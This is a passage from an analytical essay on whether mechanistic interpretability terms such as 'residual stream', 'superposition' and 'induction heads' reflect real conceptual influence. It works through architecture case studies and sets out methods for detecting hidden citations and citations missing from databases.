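This explanation is plausible, but it is based on two people's knowledge of their field, without a survey of anyone's motives. Saphra had also published in the older tradition, so she was not a neutral observer. If they are right, the spread of the label is poor evidence of conceptual influence, because a group can call its existing work mechanistic without changing how it thinks about models. Researchers have much less incentive to adopt terms such as "residual stream", which are less useful in a grant application.

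Belinkov is now a co-author of *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey with "mechanistic interpretability" in its full title. It was published in *Computational Linguistics*, a long-established journal of the older field. The survey organises the subject by causal mediation analysis, a method for finding which internal parts carry an effect from input to output. In this case an established researcher adopted the label without simply adopting the circuits program's framework.

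### What a new name can add

One reader of Casper's essay objected, without giving an argument, that reframing earlier work is valuable in itself. The history of superposition is one argument for this view. Before 2022, anyone who wanted to understand how a network could hold more features than dimensions had to combine ideas from neuroscience, mathematics and research on word embeddings, which all used different terms. The *Toy Models* group also knew of no clear demonstration that neural networks store features this way.

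The group demonstrated superposition and supplied a theory of when it happens. Compressed sensing alone could not have provided either. Its users choose their measurements to suit the task and can run a powerful algorithm to recover the original values, while a network has to learn its own directions and read them back with one simple layer. The experiments also showed that features move into superposition abruptly as they become sparser, and that networks can compute with features stored this way. For example, networks with 40 neurons learned to approximate the absolute values of 100 features, using superposition when the features were sparse. People at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI replicated some of the basic results, and the group published their comments with the article.

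Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) build on the definition in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, crediting it to *Toy Models* and connecting it to the older mathematics. In one of their cases, two features share a single dimension, with the first stored as a positive number and the second as a negative one, so that the stored value is f_1 − f_2. If the features are rarely present together, a ReLU can recover the first from the stored value and the second from its negative. If they are independent and vary equally, no linear method can explain more than half of the variation in either. Shi and colleagues found their sources partly by searching for "superposition" and "polysemanticity", so the shared names made scattered results easier to collect, although the search also required excluding quantum physics and several other uses of "superposition".

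Induction heads are the circuits program's best claim to originality. Saphra and Wiegreffe, who criticise the newer community's reading habits, say this discovery went beyond existing work. Others had described single attention heads with predictable behaviour, but the circuits researchers explained how a pair of heads works together. The result excited the older community, and some of its members now work with circuits. Their shift is harder to explain as a change of label, because they adopted a way of analysing models as well as a name for it.

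### Priority and transmission

Much of the dispute comes from confusing priority, or who first had an idea or used a term, with transmission, or where a later author learned it. Historians can settle priority by finding the earliest document, but they need evidence about the later author to settle transmission.

The history of "residual stream" shows that the first work to use a term can differ from the work that spreads it. On present evidence, Targ and colleagues used the phrase first, in March 2016. But the Bau Lab, a university group that studies neural networks, states on a course page that Anthropic's 2021 post "introduced the idea of the residual stream". This is wrong about the origin of the phrase and doubtful about the origin of the idea. It is still excellent evidence of transmission, because the course assigns the 2021 post and its students will probably learn the concept from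 it. The same reading list includes a primer on transformers by Javier Ferrando, so some students may first meet the concept there.

A citation can be wrong both about who first used a term and about where the citing paper got it. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) credits the word "polysemanticity" to *Toy Models* in 2022, although Olah and colleagues had called neurons "polysemantic" two years earlier. The 2024 paper may have taken the word from *Toy Models*, or taken it from elsewhere and cited the best-known source. *Insights on Galaxy Evolution from Interpretable Sparse Feature Networks* (2025), an astronomy paper, also credits the circuits group for superposition and polysemanticity. Its example is a network that spreads "three-armed spiral galaxy" across many neurons. This is some evidence that the terms reached astronomers through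 the circuits program, and nothing in the paper suggests that they came from Arora or Thorpe.

The wording around a term can help identify its source. An author who describes layers "reading from" and "writing to" a residual stream with limited bandwidth is drawing on the 2021 paper, directly or at second hand. A contrast between the residual stream and a pooling stream probably comes from Pohlen and colleagues. Uses before December 2021 cannot come from the published transformer paper, so an analyst should remove them from the program's total and check whether later papers by the same authors continue the older usage.

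Conceptual influence depends more on who spread an idea than on who had it first. A teacher can change how students think about a subject without having discovered any of it. The early history of these terms therefore shows that word counts overstate the circuits program's originality, but not necessarily its influence. That history would be evidence against the program's influence if later authors had learned the ideas from the older sources, but the course page and the astronomy paper suggest otherwise.

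The program may also have spread its ideas without their history. *Toy Models* discusses related work at length, and a reader can follow that discussion back to disentanglement and compressed sensing. But someone who learns "superposition" from a tutorial that begins in 2021 may not know that an older literature exists, and could spend months on a problem that readers of Bengio or Arora have already studied.

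## Whether using the words means using the ideas

Someone who picked up "residual stream" from a circuits paper may use it as nothing more than another name for the hidden state. To find out whether the ideas spread along with the words, an analyst could place each non-interpretability paper on a scale with four steps:

1. **Mention.** The authors use the term only when they describe other people's work.
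2. **Label.** They use it for part of their own model or method, but an older name would do just as well.
3. **Reasoning.** They reach a conclusion that depends on the idea behind the term.
4. **Design.** They build or change something, and their stated reason for doing so depends on the idea.

A paper on a new kind of layer might list induction heads among earlier discoveries, which is a mention, or call an attention head in its own model an induction head, which is a label. It might argue that a layer unable to compare tokens will be bad at continuing patterns, which is reasoning. If it then adds a component that lets the layer compare tokens, it goes further and uses the idea in design.

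The scale splits the "Idea" code for citation contexts into reasoning and design, and it also works for papers that cite no circuits research. Each paper gets the highest step that its text supports. As with citation contexts, a term counts as a label rather than reasoning if the argument still holds without the idea.

The scale measures how authors use an idea but not where they got it, so the analyst has to record separately whether they credit the circuits program. Published reasons can also be tidier than the real ones, since a team may try twenty designs and then work out an explanation for the one that succeeds.

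### Wider residual streams

In an ordinary transformer, every layer reads the whole residual stream, so widening the stream requires larger weight matrices throughout the model. Since 2024, several groups have built models in which the stream is wider than the input to each layer. These models seem promising places to look for conceptual influence, because Elhage and colleagues had described the stream in 2021 as a channel with limited capacity.

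The best-known example comes from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *mHC*, refined an earlier design called hyper-connections, which runs several residual streams side by side, usually four. The update rule is:

X_(l+1) = B X_l + C F(A X_l)

X_l holds all the streams at layer l. The weights in A combine them into one input of ordinary size, F is the layer's own calculation, and the weights in C distribute its output across the streams. The matrix B mixes the streams with one another.

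The mixing can make training unstable because its effects multiply. If each of 60 mixing steps enlarged a signal by 14 per cent, the signal would grow about 2,600-fold. Xie and colleagues measured gains of up to about 3,000 in a model with 27 billion parameters. They solved this by requiring that B contain no negative numbers and that each row and column sum to 1. For example, if two streams hold 4 and 2, and the rows of B are (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7), the streams hold 3.4 and 2.6 after mixing, and the total is still 6. With this constraint, the largest gain fell to about 1.6.

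Xie and colleagues write about widening the residual stream, reading from it and writing to it. DeepSeek (2026) then used this design in DeepSeek-V4 and also described it as expanding the stream's width. A term count would record both papers as successes for the circuits vocabulary.

The reference list of the mHC paper contains no circuits research. Xie and colleagues credit hyper-connections for the basic design and the 2016 work on residual networks for the principle behind their constraint, that a signal should be able to pass unchanged from early layers to late ones. Their argument about stability works equally well with "hidden state" in place of "residual stream", so the term is just a label as far as the paper's main contribution is concerned.

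Xie and colleagues go further in one passage, pointing out that hyper-connections separate the stream's information capacity from the size of each layer's input, so developers can scale up the stream as well as computation and data. This argument depends on treating the stream as a channel with limited capacity, so it counts as reasoning.

### Following the references back

The original design came from ByteDance, another Chinese company, and had a different motivation. In *Hyper-Connections*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024) wanted to avoid a trade-off in choosing where a network rescales its numbers. Rescaling before each layer keeps the training signal strong, but the deeper layers' outputs become too similar to one another. Rescaling after each layer reduces that problem but weakens the training signal on its way back to early layers. Zhu and colleagues let the network learn the strength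 of its connections instead of fixing it in advance.

Zhu and colleagues call the parallel streams "hidden vectors" and cite no circuits paper. DeepSeek's researchers applied the language of stream width more than a year later, to a design that already worked. Zhu and colleagues also compared their method with AltUp, an earlier way to widen what they call the "hidden dimension" with little extra computation, so people had already pursued the same goal under another name.

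Zhu and colleagues' results fit the circuits picture. With one stream, a billion-parameter model did slightly worse than the ordinary version (a loss of 2.819 against 2.811, where lower is better). With four streams, the loss fell to 2.781. Someone who thought of the stream as short of room would have expected extra streams to help, but they explained the result through the rescaling trade-off, without needing that picture.

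Mak and Flanigan (2025) open the abstract of *Residual Matrix Transformers* by crediting the 2021 transformer paper with the picture of the residual stream as a "memory bus" where layers store and retrieve features. They reason that the stream's size limits how many features it can hold, and look for a way to enlarge it without enlarging the rest of the model.

Their solution was to replace each token's vector with a matrix that works as a simple memory. To store a piece of data, a layer multiplies it by a key and adds the result to the matrix. For example, storing (2, 5) under the key (1, 0) and (3, 1) under the key (0, 1) gives a matrix with rows (2, 5) and (3, 1). Reading with the key (0, 1) returns (3, 1). Longer keys make the matrix bigger without changing the length of the data the layers handle. In a model the size of GPT-2 medium, doubling the size of an ordinary stream doubles the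 number of parameters and increases computation by about 94 per cent, while doubling the size of the matrix increases each by less than 1 per cent.

The new model reached the same training loss as an ordinary transformer with 25 per cent fewer parameters, 41 per cent fewer tokens and 58 per cent less computation. Training still took 4 per cent longer because each step was slow. Mak and Flanigan also trained a version with a stream of ordinary size, which performed about the same as a standard transformer (3.42 against 3.43). The benefit therefore came from the larger stream, as their reasoning implied. Their largest ordinary transformer had only 405 million parameters, so the experiment provides little evidence about models of DeepSeek-V4's size, but the paper clearly belongs under design. Its reason for adding the new component comes from the 2021 picture, which it credits explicitly.

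The mHC paper by Xie and colleagues cites Mak and Flanigan, who cite the 2021 paper. This link is weak because the mHC paper's citation appears in a list of nine works on widening the stream, and the design that DeepSeek improved came out nine months before Mak and Flanigan's preprint. At most, the link could explain the passage about capacity.

### How later teams use the terms

By 2026 the vocabulary was routine in this line of work. *GHC* (2026), another variant of hyper-connections, introduces the ordinary residual connection by explaining that each branch reads the accumulated state and adds its output back to the stream. *KromHC* (Zhou, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives "width of the residual stream" a local meaning, the number of parallel streams. A stream of width 4 in this sense can hold thousands of numbers, and that total would be its width in the 2021 sense.

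González-Martínez, Nazari and colleagues (2026), in *Depth Memory*, make much more use of the idea. They treat the flow of information between layers as a problem of storage and retrieval, and describe several existing designs by how layers read from and write to one or more streams. From this they derive a design that adds a separate memory alongside the residual stream and updates that memory at each layer to reconstruct what earlier layers produced as accurately as possible. A model with this design and 1.5 billion parameters had a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) of 9.15, compared with 9.48 for an ordinary transformer and 9.25 for mHC. When they fed layers only from the memory, the model did worse than an ordinary transformer.

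This clearly counts as design, but the reference list omits the 2021 paper. González-Martínez and colleagues connect their approach to 1972 work on associative memory and to recent research on attention. The text alone is not enough to tell whether they took the idea from circuits research without citing it or arrived at the same idea from older research on memory.

Useful ideas about reading and writing can also come out of experiments. Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Design of Hyper-Connections*, switched parts of the mHC design on and off in a model with 15 billion parameters and compared average scores on five benchmarks:

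| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 52.4 |
| mHC, with constrained mixing | 55.0 |
| Learned reading and writing, no mixing | 55.4 |
| Fixed reading, learned writing, no mixing | 53.6 |
| Learned reading, fixed writing, no mixing | 52.8 |
| Fixed reading and writing, unconstrained mixing | 56.0 |

Learned reading and writing are enough to match mHC. Unconstrained mixing is also enough, but it risks instability. Zhang and colleagues kept the reading and writing and dropped the mixing. They justify this choice with the measurements and do not cite the 2021 paper, so the prominence of "read" and "write" in their design is poor evidence that the circuits picture led them to it.

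The result also weakens a conclusion in the mHC paper. Xie and colleagues found that mixing accounted for 0.022 of a total loss reduction of 0.027, and concluded that exchanging information within the stream was critically important. But they measured unconstrained mixing, and in Zhang and colleagues' tests constrained mixing added almost nothing. Reasoning with a shared picture can influence researchers even when it misleads them.

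### Superposition as an explanation of scaling laws

Larger language models make better predictions, and the improvement follows a regular curve called a scaling law. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) uses superposition to explain part of this curve. It is a borderline case for a count of non-interpretability papers. It analyses language models, but instead of explaining what any particular part of a network does, it explains why size helps, which is a central question for people who train models.

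They took the toy model from *Toy Models of Superposition* and made small changes, mainly to how they generated the data. The model squeezes a list of n features into m dimensions, with m much smaller than n, and tries to recover the list:

h = Wᵀx, y = ReLU(Wh + b)

Here x is the list of features, h is the compressed version, y is the reconstruction and b is a set of learned offsets. Each row of W is the direction for one feature, and the loss is the squared difference between y and x. Liu and colleagues could control how much superposition the model used by changing weight decay, a training setting that normally shrinks weights.

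With weak superposition, the model stores the most common features and leaves out the rest, so the loss comes from the missing features. How quickly the loss falls as the model's width m increases then depends on how quickly feature frequency falls with rank. If the i-th most common feature appears with a frequency proportional to 1/i^1.2, the loss falls only as 1/m^0.2.

With strong superposition, the model stores every feature, and the loss comes from overlaps between their directions. The squared coordinates of a direction of length 1 in m dimensions sum to 1, so they average 1/m. If the other directions are spread evenly, their average squared overlap with it is also about 1/m. Reading one feature therefore picks up errors from the others, and the squared errors shrink in proportion to 1/m, so doubling the width m halves the loss.

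In the toy model this held for many patterns of feature frequency, but not when common features dominated too heavily. If frequency falls as 1/i^α and α is above about 1.5, the loss falls roughly as 1/m^(2(α−1)), which is faster than 1/m.

Liu and colleagues then compared the prediction with four families of open language models, with sizes from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and fitted the formula:

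loss = C / m^a + constant

The constant covers the loss that greater width cannot remove, such as loss from the unpredictability of language. The fitted exponent a was 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted value of 1. At 0.91, doubling the width cuts the part of the loss that depends on width by about 47 per cent instead of 50. A separate calculation from published results for Chinchilla, a series of models from DeepMind, gave 0.88 ± 0.06. Token frequencies in real text have an exponent close to 1. Weak superposition would predict a much slower improvement at that exponent, so the comparison favours strong superposition over weak.

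It does not show that superposition causes the scaling law. Shi and colleagues note in their 2026 survey that the 1/m prediction depends on evenly spread directions and on the pattern of feature frequencies. They add that the measurements concern the output layer, where the model turns its final vector into token predictions, and do not identify what drives the loss in the rest of the network. A better test would change the width or the feature frequencies and check whether the amount of overlap predicts the change in loss.

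Wider models are usually deeper too, which makes the exponent harder to interpret. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the loss must come from the layers' processing rather than storage, and they have to assume this part shrinks at a similar rate. They also mention another theory that predicts a loss proportional to 1/m without superposition, although it mainly applies to models with more parameters than their task needs.

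The paper clearly reaches the reasoning step, however good its explanation turns out to be, because its derivation of 1/m depends on the idea of overlapping features. The source of that idea is also clear. Liu and colleagues cite Arora and colleagues' earlier work on word senses, but they adapted the 2022 toy model and credit the circuits group for it.

Liu and colleagues suggest that encouraging superposition could help smaller models match larger ones. As support, they point to nGPT, an existing architecture that keeps its vectors at a fixed length and trains faster, and interpret its success as a possible effect of stronger superposition. Because this explanation came after nGPT was built, it is not evidence that the idea of superposition influenced nGPT's design.

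### Induction heads as a test for new architectures

State-space models are an alternative to attention. They keep a fixed-size summary of the text and update it with each new token, rather than comparing each token with all the earlier ones, so long texts take less computation to process. In 2022 they still performed worse than transformers on language, and the team that developed H3, an early state-space language model, used two small artificial tasks to find out why.

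In the task named after induction heads, a special token appears early in a sequence, followed by another token. When the special token returns at the end, the model has to recall which token followed it the first time. In the other task, associative recall, the model sees pairs of letters and numbers and then has to give the number that went with a given letter. S4D, an older state-space model, scored 35.6 per cent on the induction task and 86.0 per cent on associative recall. Attention scored 100 per cent on both.

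The H3 team concluded that existing state-space models were bad at recalling earlier tokens and at comparing tokens with one another, so they designed a layer to do both. One component shifts information along the sequence so the layer can link a token to the one before it. Another stores information, and multiplications between them let the layer compare what it has stored with the current token. This resembles how an induction head uses the output of an earlier head. H3 scored 100 per cent on the induction task and 99.8 per cent on associative recall.

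This counts as design, because the diagnosis determined what the team built. Researchers had used associative recall to test memory in neural networks since at least 2016, so the H3 team would probably have had a suitable task without any circuits research. However, S4D looked much less deficient on that older task than on the induction task, so the induction task contributed more than a name.

Two well-known architecture papers from 2023, Hyena and Mamba, continued the practice. Hyena extended the induction and recall tests with larger vocabularies and longer sequences, and used them to guide its design. Mamba combined the induction task with a copying task to argue that a model must be able to choose what to remember based on its input, whereas earlier state-space models applied the same update to every token. After training on sequences of 256 tokens, Mamba solved the induction task on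 sequences of more than a million. The copying task alone would have supported the same design choice, so Mamba depends less on the idea than H3 does. The three papers are not independent, since Tri Dao co-wrote all of them.

In more recent work, the tests have stayed in use more than the term "induction head" has. The Kimi Linear team tested its October 2025 architecture, which mixes attention with an alternative that needs less compute, on reversing sequences, recalling several stored pairs (a harder version of associative recall) and keeping track of stacks. For Mamba-3, the emphasis moved to tasks such as parity (whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones), which require a model to track something that changes. The 2026 teams working on wider streams mostly compared their designs by loss, perplexity and standard benchmarks. Counts of "induction head" in architecture papers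 could therefore fall even while designers kept asking whether a model can find and reuse an earlier token.

### Labels for existing designs, or aids to thought

The history of hyper-connections is the sceptics' best evidence. Engineers wanted to fix a problem with training signals, found that parallel hidden vectors helped, and later adopted a convenient name for what they had built. The name had already appeared in print in 2016. On this view, nGPT's reinterpretation through superposition follows the same pattern, and circuits terms mostly describe successes that other kinds of research produced. This would also fit Mosbach and colleagues' finding that 28 of the 50 most cited papers outside interpretability were not highly influenced by any interpretability work.

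Defenders of the circuits program can answer that a shared picture makes some designs easier to think of. Thinking of the "hidden state" as a channel between layers, rather than as the size of the whole model, makes it natural to ask whether the channel could grow while the layers stay the same size. Mak and Flanigan asked this and said where the idea came from. H3 supports the same argument for induction heads, although the older recall task weakens the case somewhat. The scaling-law paper supports it only for explanation, because nobody in that case had yet built anything based on the theory.

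The two accounts are compatible, since hyper-connections show only that the circuits picture was unnecessary for one design and the matrix memory shows that it was useful for another. They differ on which kind of case is more common, and a few prominent examples cannot settle that. An analyst would have to apply the scale to a random sample of papers that use the terms, with two people grading each paper independently. If most papers reached only the "label" level, as the main argument of the mHC paper does, a raw term count would greatly overstate conceptual influence. The sample would also need papers that describe layers reading and writing without using any circuits term, because *Depth Memory* develops that picture extensively without citing the 2021 paper.

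## Whether a missing citation means missing influence

Suppose a paper describes layers that read from and write to a residual stream, but a citation database shows no reference from it to the 2021 transformer paper. Its authors may have learned the idea elsewhere, or they may have learned it from the circuits program and thought it too familiar to need a source. They may also have cited the 2021 paper, and the database lost the reference. A citation count would show no influence in any of these cases.

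### Ideas too familiar to cite

In 1968 the sociologist Robert Merton described how scientists stop citing a discovery once it becomes common knowledge, which he called "obliteration by incorporation". Eugene Garfield, who created the Science Citation Index, wrote about the idea in 1975. Meng, Varol and Barabási (2024), in *Hidden Citations Obscure True Impact in Science*, give the example of general relativity, whose specialists rarely cite Einstein's 1915 paper. Merton considered this the highest form of acknowledgement, but citation counts don't measure it.

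The phrase "Nash equilibrium" is a good test because it includes its source's name. In game theory, it means a situation in which no player can do better by changing strategy alone. The information scientist Katherine McCain collected almost 5,300 database records from 1950 to 2008 for publications that cited either of two papers by John Nash, used the phrase, or did both. Half had been published since 2002. In each year of the last decade she studied, 60 to 70 per cent of these publications used the phrase without citing either paper. A citation count for those years would have to be multiplied by 2.5 to 3.3 to include them.

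The number of these uncited uses grew over the whole period, as Merton's idea predicts. But their share of all credit stayed fairly stable in the last decade, even though the phrase was spreading quickly. The share also varied between subjects, so we can't assume McCain's figures apply to machine learning.

McCain returned to the subject in *Mining full-text journal articles to assess obliteration by incorporation* (2015), which tracked Herbert Simon's terms "bounded rationality" and "satisficing" in economics, management and psychology journals from 1987 to 2011. This time she also looked for citation substitution, in which an author credits a different work for the idea. For example, an engineer might learn about the residual stream from a survey and cite only the survey.

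### How to find hidden citations

A hidden citation is a clear reference in the text to a discovery, without a citation of the work that introduced it. Earlier researchers had looked for hidden citations by hand, one phrase at a time. Meng and colleagues automated the search and applied it to the full text of 708,484 physics papers from the preprint server arXiv. Full text matters because earlier research they cite found that about 90 per cent of obliteration happens in the main text.

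For each cited work, they collected the passages in which other papers cited it and treated the collection as one document. They then ran a topic model, which assigned every occurrence of a phrase to a topic. Two proportions determine which phrases and papers belong together:

P(topic | phrase) = (occurrences of the phrase assigned to the topic) / (all occurrences of the phrase)

P(paper | topic) = (phrase occurrences in the topic that come from passages citing the paper) / (all phrase occurrences in the topic)

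A phrase is a catchphrase if the model assigns more than 95% of its occurrences to the same topic. A paper is foundational if more than 5% of a topic's phrase occurrences come from passages citing it. For example, "quantum discord", a measure of correlation between quantum systems, occurred 1,919 times, and the model assigned 1,916 of these (99.8%) to the same topic, so it is a catchphrase. The topic contained 9,742 phrase occurrences, and 2,091 of them (21.5%) came from passages citing one paper from 2001, so that paper is foundational.

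A paper that contains the catchphrase "quantum discord" but cites none of that topic's foundational papers counts as one hidden citation. The strict threshold for catchphrases excludes general terms such as "quantum mechanics", and the loose threshold for papers allows a topic to have several foundational papers.

Meng and colleagues also measured exclusivity with conditional entropy, which is zero if every citation near a phrase goes to the same paper and rises as the citations spread over more papers. It was 4.07 for "quantum discord" and 6.73 for "quantum mechanics".

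### How common they are in physics

The method found 343 physics topics with 880 foundational papers. On average, these papers had 0.98 hidden citations for every explicit one, so counting only explicit citations would miss about half of the credit. The ratio varied widely, and was 8.8 for the 1981 paper that introduced cosmological inflation.

The average of 0.98 is less certain than the finding that hidden citations are common. Meng and colleagues call their figures for individual papers provisional, because the method finds hidden citations for a whole topic and then divides them among the topic's papers. They also report that a topic with 5,000 citations typically has about 1,000 hidden ones, or one for every five. A few papers like the one on inflation may be raising the average.

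Foundational papers are also cited unusually often. They averaged 434 explicit citations each, compared with 1.4 for all physics papers in the collection. The results therefore apply to ideas that a field has already accepted and can't show how much credit an ordinary paper loses.

The chance that a paper using a catchphrase also cited a foundational paper fell by about 20 per cent over 20 years. At that rate, age would explain few of the hidden citations of a paper from December 2021. How much a topic is discussed seems to matter more. Topics with more mentions tended to have a lower chance that a mention came with a citation (a correlation of −0.611), while the number of citations had almost no correlation with that chance (0.016).

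Some of the −0.611 may come from the calculation itself, because the number of mentions is also the denominator of the chance that a paper using the phrase cites its source. Suppose two topics each have 300 papers that use the phrase and cite its source. If 400 papers use the phrase in one topic and 1,500 do in the other, the chances are 75 and 20 per cent. Even so, hidden citations can appear quickly. Meng and colleagues found them for the 2016 discovery of gravitational waves and a 2017 dark matter experiment, using data that end in January 2019.

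Much of the credit missing from direct citations goes to other works. For three of the four topics that Meng and colleagues examined most closely, about 60 per cent of hidden citations came from papers that cited another work that cited a foundational paper. In one branch of theoretical physics, the most common substitute was a review that shared authors with the foundational papers, and in another it was a pair of books. When Meng and colleagues counted these indirect citations, the chance that a mention carried some credit rose over time.

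The mHC paper would fit this pattern, since Mak and Flanigan's paper links it to the 2021 paper. But an indirect route is weak evidence in a small field. Meng and colleagues compared their routes with references drawn at random from all of arXiv, and almost none of those led to the foundational papers. Transformer researchers cite many of the same works, so a fairer comparison would use transformer papers that don't contain the phrase "residual stream". If 60 per cent of papers using the phrase had an indirect route to the 2021 paper, and 50 per cent of the others did too, the routes would be weak evidence of where authors learned it.

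The data end more than a year before *Zoom In*, so they contain nothing about the circuits program. The closest evidence is a smaller analysis of computer science, which found hidden citations for old topics such as the Kalman filter (a way of refining estimates as new measurements arrive) and for newer ones such as deep reinforcement learning. Meng and colleagues count 818,311 full-text papers in this collection, but their supplementary table shows that only 120,072 are citing papers and that most of the rest are works those papers cite. The evidence for computer science is therefore thinner than the larger number suggests, but there is no obvious reason for machine learning to be an exception.

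### Testing three circuits terms

An analyst could run the same method on machine learning papers from 2020 onwards. The counts in this table are invented, but they show how the test for catchphrases would work.

| Phrase | Occurrences | Assigned to the circuits topic | P(topic given phrase) | Catchphrase? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "residual stream" | 2,000 | 1,960 | 0.98 | Yes |
| "monosemantic" | 500 | 480 | 0.96 | Yes, narrowly |
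| "superposition" | 3,000 | 1,200 | 0.40 | No |

"Residual stream" would probably pass because it has few other uses. "Monosemantic" is less certain to pass, since six more uses in the linguistic sense would make it fail in this example. "Superposition" would almost certainly fail in any collection that included papers on quantum computing. Even if the analyst removed most of those papers, 64 uses in other senses would make it fail despite the 1,200 in the circuits sense.

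The method can also test longer phrases, so "superposition hypothesis" might pass where "superposition" fails. But searching for the longer phrase would miss every author who writes only that features are "in superposition". Hidden citations of *Toy Models of Superposition* would then look rare, even if the idea had become so familiar that nobody cited it.

Some uses would be hard even for a person to assign. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka cite a paper by Yun and colleagues whose title describes a word's representation inside a transformer as "a linear superposition of transformer factors". Its subject and vocabulary are close to those of circuits research, so a topic model might well put it in the circuits topic. The phrase would then look more exclusive to circuits research than it is, because the model would have counted a separate line of work as part of that topic.

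Unusually, the circuits program also chose many of its own names, putting "superposition" and "monosemanticity" in its titles. For 78.8 per cent of the foundational papers in physics, the catchphrase doesn't appear in the title or abstract, and Meng and colleagues conclude that other researchers usually supplied it later. About a quarter of the papers had catchphrases containing a person's name.

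"Residual stream" is closer to the usual pattern, because the term doesn't appear in the title or opening paragraphs of the 2021 paper. The title-and-abstract search that Arts and colleagues used would therefore probably credit it to another paper. The same problem would affect most foundational papers in physics.

One result from physics supports counting terms. Papers that cited the source of a concept almost always named the concept too, so a search for the catchphrase found nearly every paper that a citation search would, plus the hidden citations. This was less true of datasets and software, which authors often cited without naming. The 2021 paper might fit both patterns, because some authors cite it for the residual stream and others just as a reference for the whole field.

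### Who owns the phrase

A more serious problem is that the method credits every uncited use of a catchphrase to the topic's foundational papers. That is reasonable for "quantum discord", because physicists agree on where it came from. But critics of the circuits program dispute the credit for "residual stream" and "superposition", partly because they question whether the ideas belong to the program or to earlier work, so the method assumes part of what is in dispute.

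The threshold for foundational papers would not settle this. In an invented example, the circuits topic contains 10,000 phrase occurrences, of which 2,400 come from passages citing the 2021 paper, 1,900 from passages citing *Toy Models* and 300 from passages citing Arora and colleagues' work on word senses. The two circuits papers, with proportions of 0.24 and 0.19, pass the threshold of 0.05, and Arora's paper, at 0.03, fails. If an author had learned about superposition from Arora's paper and cited nobody, the method would attribute the influence to the circuits program.

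Authors who already cite the circuits papers would therefore determine who gets credit for everyone else's uncited uses. If they cite those papers because the papers are famous, the method will add to that fame.

The validation in physics would not reveal this kind of error, because it tested whether the algorithm agrees with opinion in the field. Meng and colleagues asked specialists in two areas to identify the foundational papers for ten randomly chosen topics each, and the algorithm found 90 per cent of the specialists' choices. In machine learning, the algorithm could agree with specialists and still be wrong. They might well name the 2021 paper as the source of "residual stream", as the Bau Lab's course page does, although the phrase was in print in 2016.

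Hidden citations are better evidence that a paper spread an idea than that the idea first appeared there. If most people who write "residual stream" learned it directly or indirectly from the 2021 paper, crediting their uncited uses to that paper gives a fair estimate of its reach, even if someone else used the phrase first. An analyst could test whether most people did learn it that way by tracing indirect routes from each uncited use to the 2021 paper and to the earlier works, then asking a sample of the writers where they learned the term.

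### References that databases lose

Databases miss some citations that papers do contain. They are especially likely to miss citations of the 2021 paper because it first appeared as a web page. Its suggested citation gives the authors, title, year, the name *Transformer Circuits Thread* and a web address, but no volume, page numbers or DOI (the permanent identifier that publishers give to most journal articles and that databases use to match references).

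The suggested citation has no volume, issue or page number, and authors have filled these gaps in different ways. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) and *Beyond Importance* (2026) both place the paper in volume 1, issue 1, at page 12. *Transformers Provably Learn Sparse Token Selection While Fully-Connected Nets Cannot* (2024) gives only volume 1. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) gives neither a publication nor an address. *Hidden Activations Are Not Enough* (2024) lists the paper twice, as 2021a and 2021b.

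Two teams are unlikely to give the same wrong page number independently, so both probably copied the reference from another paper or a citation generator. Simkin and Roychowdhury used repeated misprints to estimate how many people read what they cite. A copied misprint is weaker evidence today that someone didn't read the paper, because a careful reader may still let software write the reference.

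Some later circuits papers have a different problem because they exist in two versions. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) cites the arXiv version of *Toy Models*, while *Semantic Regexes* (2025) cites the web version. A database that doesn't link the two will split the citation count. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), the circuits group's longer study of induction heads, also has an arXiv version, so databases can track it more easily than the 2021 paper that introduced these heads. If the later paper had more recorded citations, some of the difference might come from the format.

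Another case arose in May 2026, when Templeton and colleagues posted *Scaling Monosemanticity* on arXiv, two years after publishing it online. The arXiv title page keeps the original date, 21 May 2024, and links to the web version, so readers can easily see that the two are the same work. A database that matches titles may merge them, but one that relies on identifiers may count their citations separately. If it also used the posting date, papers from 2024 would appear to cite a work from 2026. Citation counts made after May 2026 should therefore include a search for both records.

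### What the databases cover

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of how Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex and Google Scholar record the 2021 paper, but the way each service works suggests what could go wrong. Santa Clara University's library guide *Semantic Scholar* lists that service's sources as publishers, data providers and web crawls. A report on a company website would most likely enter through a crawl. Google Scholar also crawls the web and can list a work that appears only in other papers' references, so it may find more citations of web reports but also create duplicate entries from faulty references.

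OpenAlex is riskier for this purpose. It counts only "source" references, those it has linked to works in its own database, according to SUB Göttingen's *Is Semantic Scholar suitable for enriching references in OpenAlex?*, a university library's comparison of about 37.5 million journal articles. If OpenAlex has no record of a web report, or fails to match a reference to the record, it doesn't count the citation. Data Leverage References, a small bibliography site, lists the 2021 paper by Elhage and colleagues as "Not found in external databases". The site doesn't name the databases it searched, so this is only a hint that the paper is hard to find automatically.

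In *Mechanist*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) describe an AI system that proposes and tests explanations of how models work. To give it a literature to search, they selected interpretability papers from a collection based on OpenAlex. Because some research blogs are "not indexed by conventional academic databases", they added these separately, mainly from the research pages of Anthropic and Goodfire, another company that works on interpretability. The combined collection contains about 13,000 papers and blogs.

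This is a good way to make web reports searchable, but it doesn't recover their citations. Wang and colleagues used OpenAlex identifiers to preserve the links between papers and the works they cite, and a blog that OpenAlex doesn't index has no such identifier. Three people checked 100 records and found them more than 90 per cent accurate, but checking existing records can't show which reports are missing.

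The 2021 paper could be one of them. Anthropic's research page for Elhage and colleagues contains little more than the title and a link to the full report on another site. Wang and colleagues removed documents with too little text, so they might have discarded this page if a program collected it without following the link.

References missing from a database can also inflate a count of hidden citations. Suppose 1,000 papers use "residual stream" and 700 of them cite the 2021 paper, but the database records only 525 of those citations. The analyst would count 475 hidden citations instead of 300, because the database is missing 175 citations that the papers did include.

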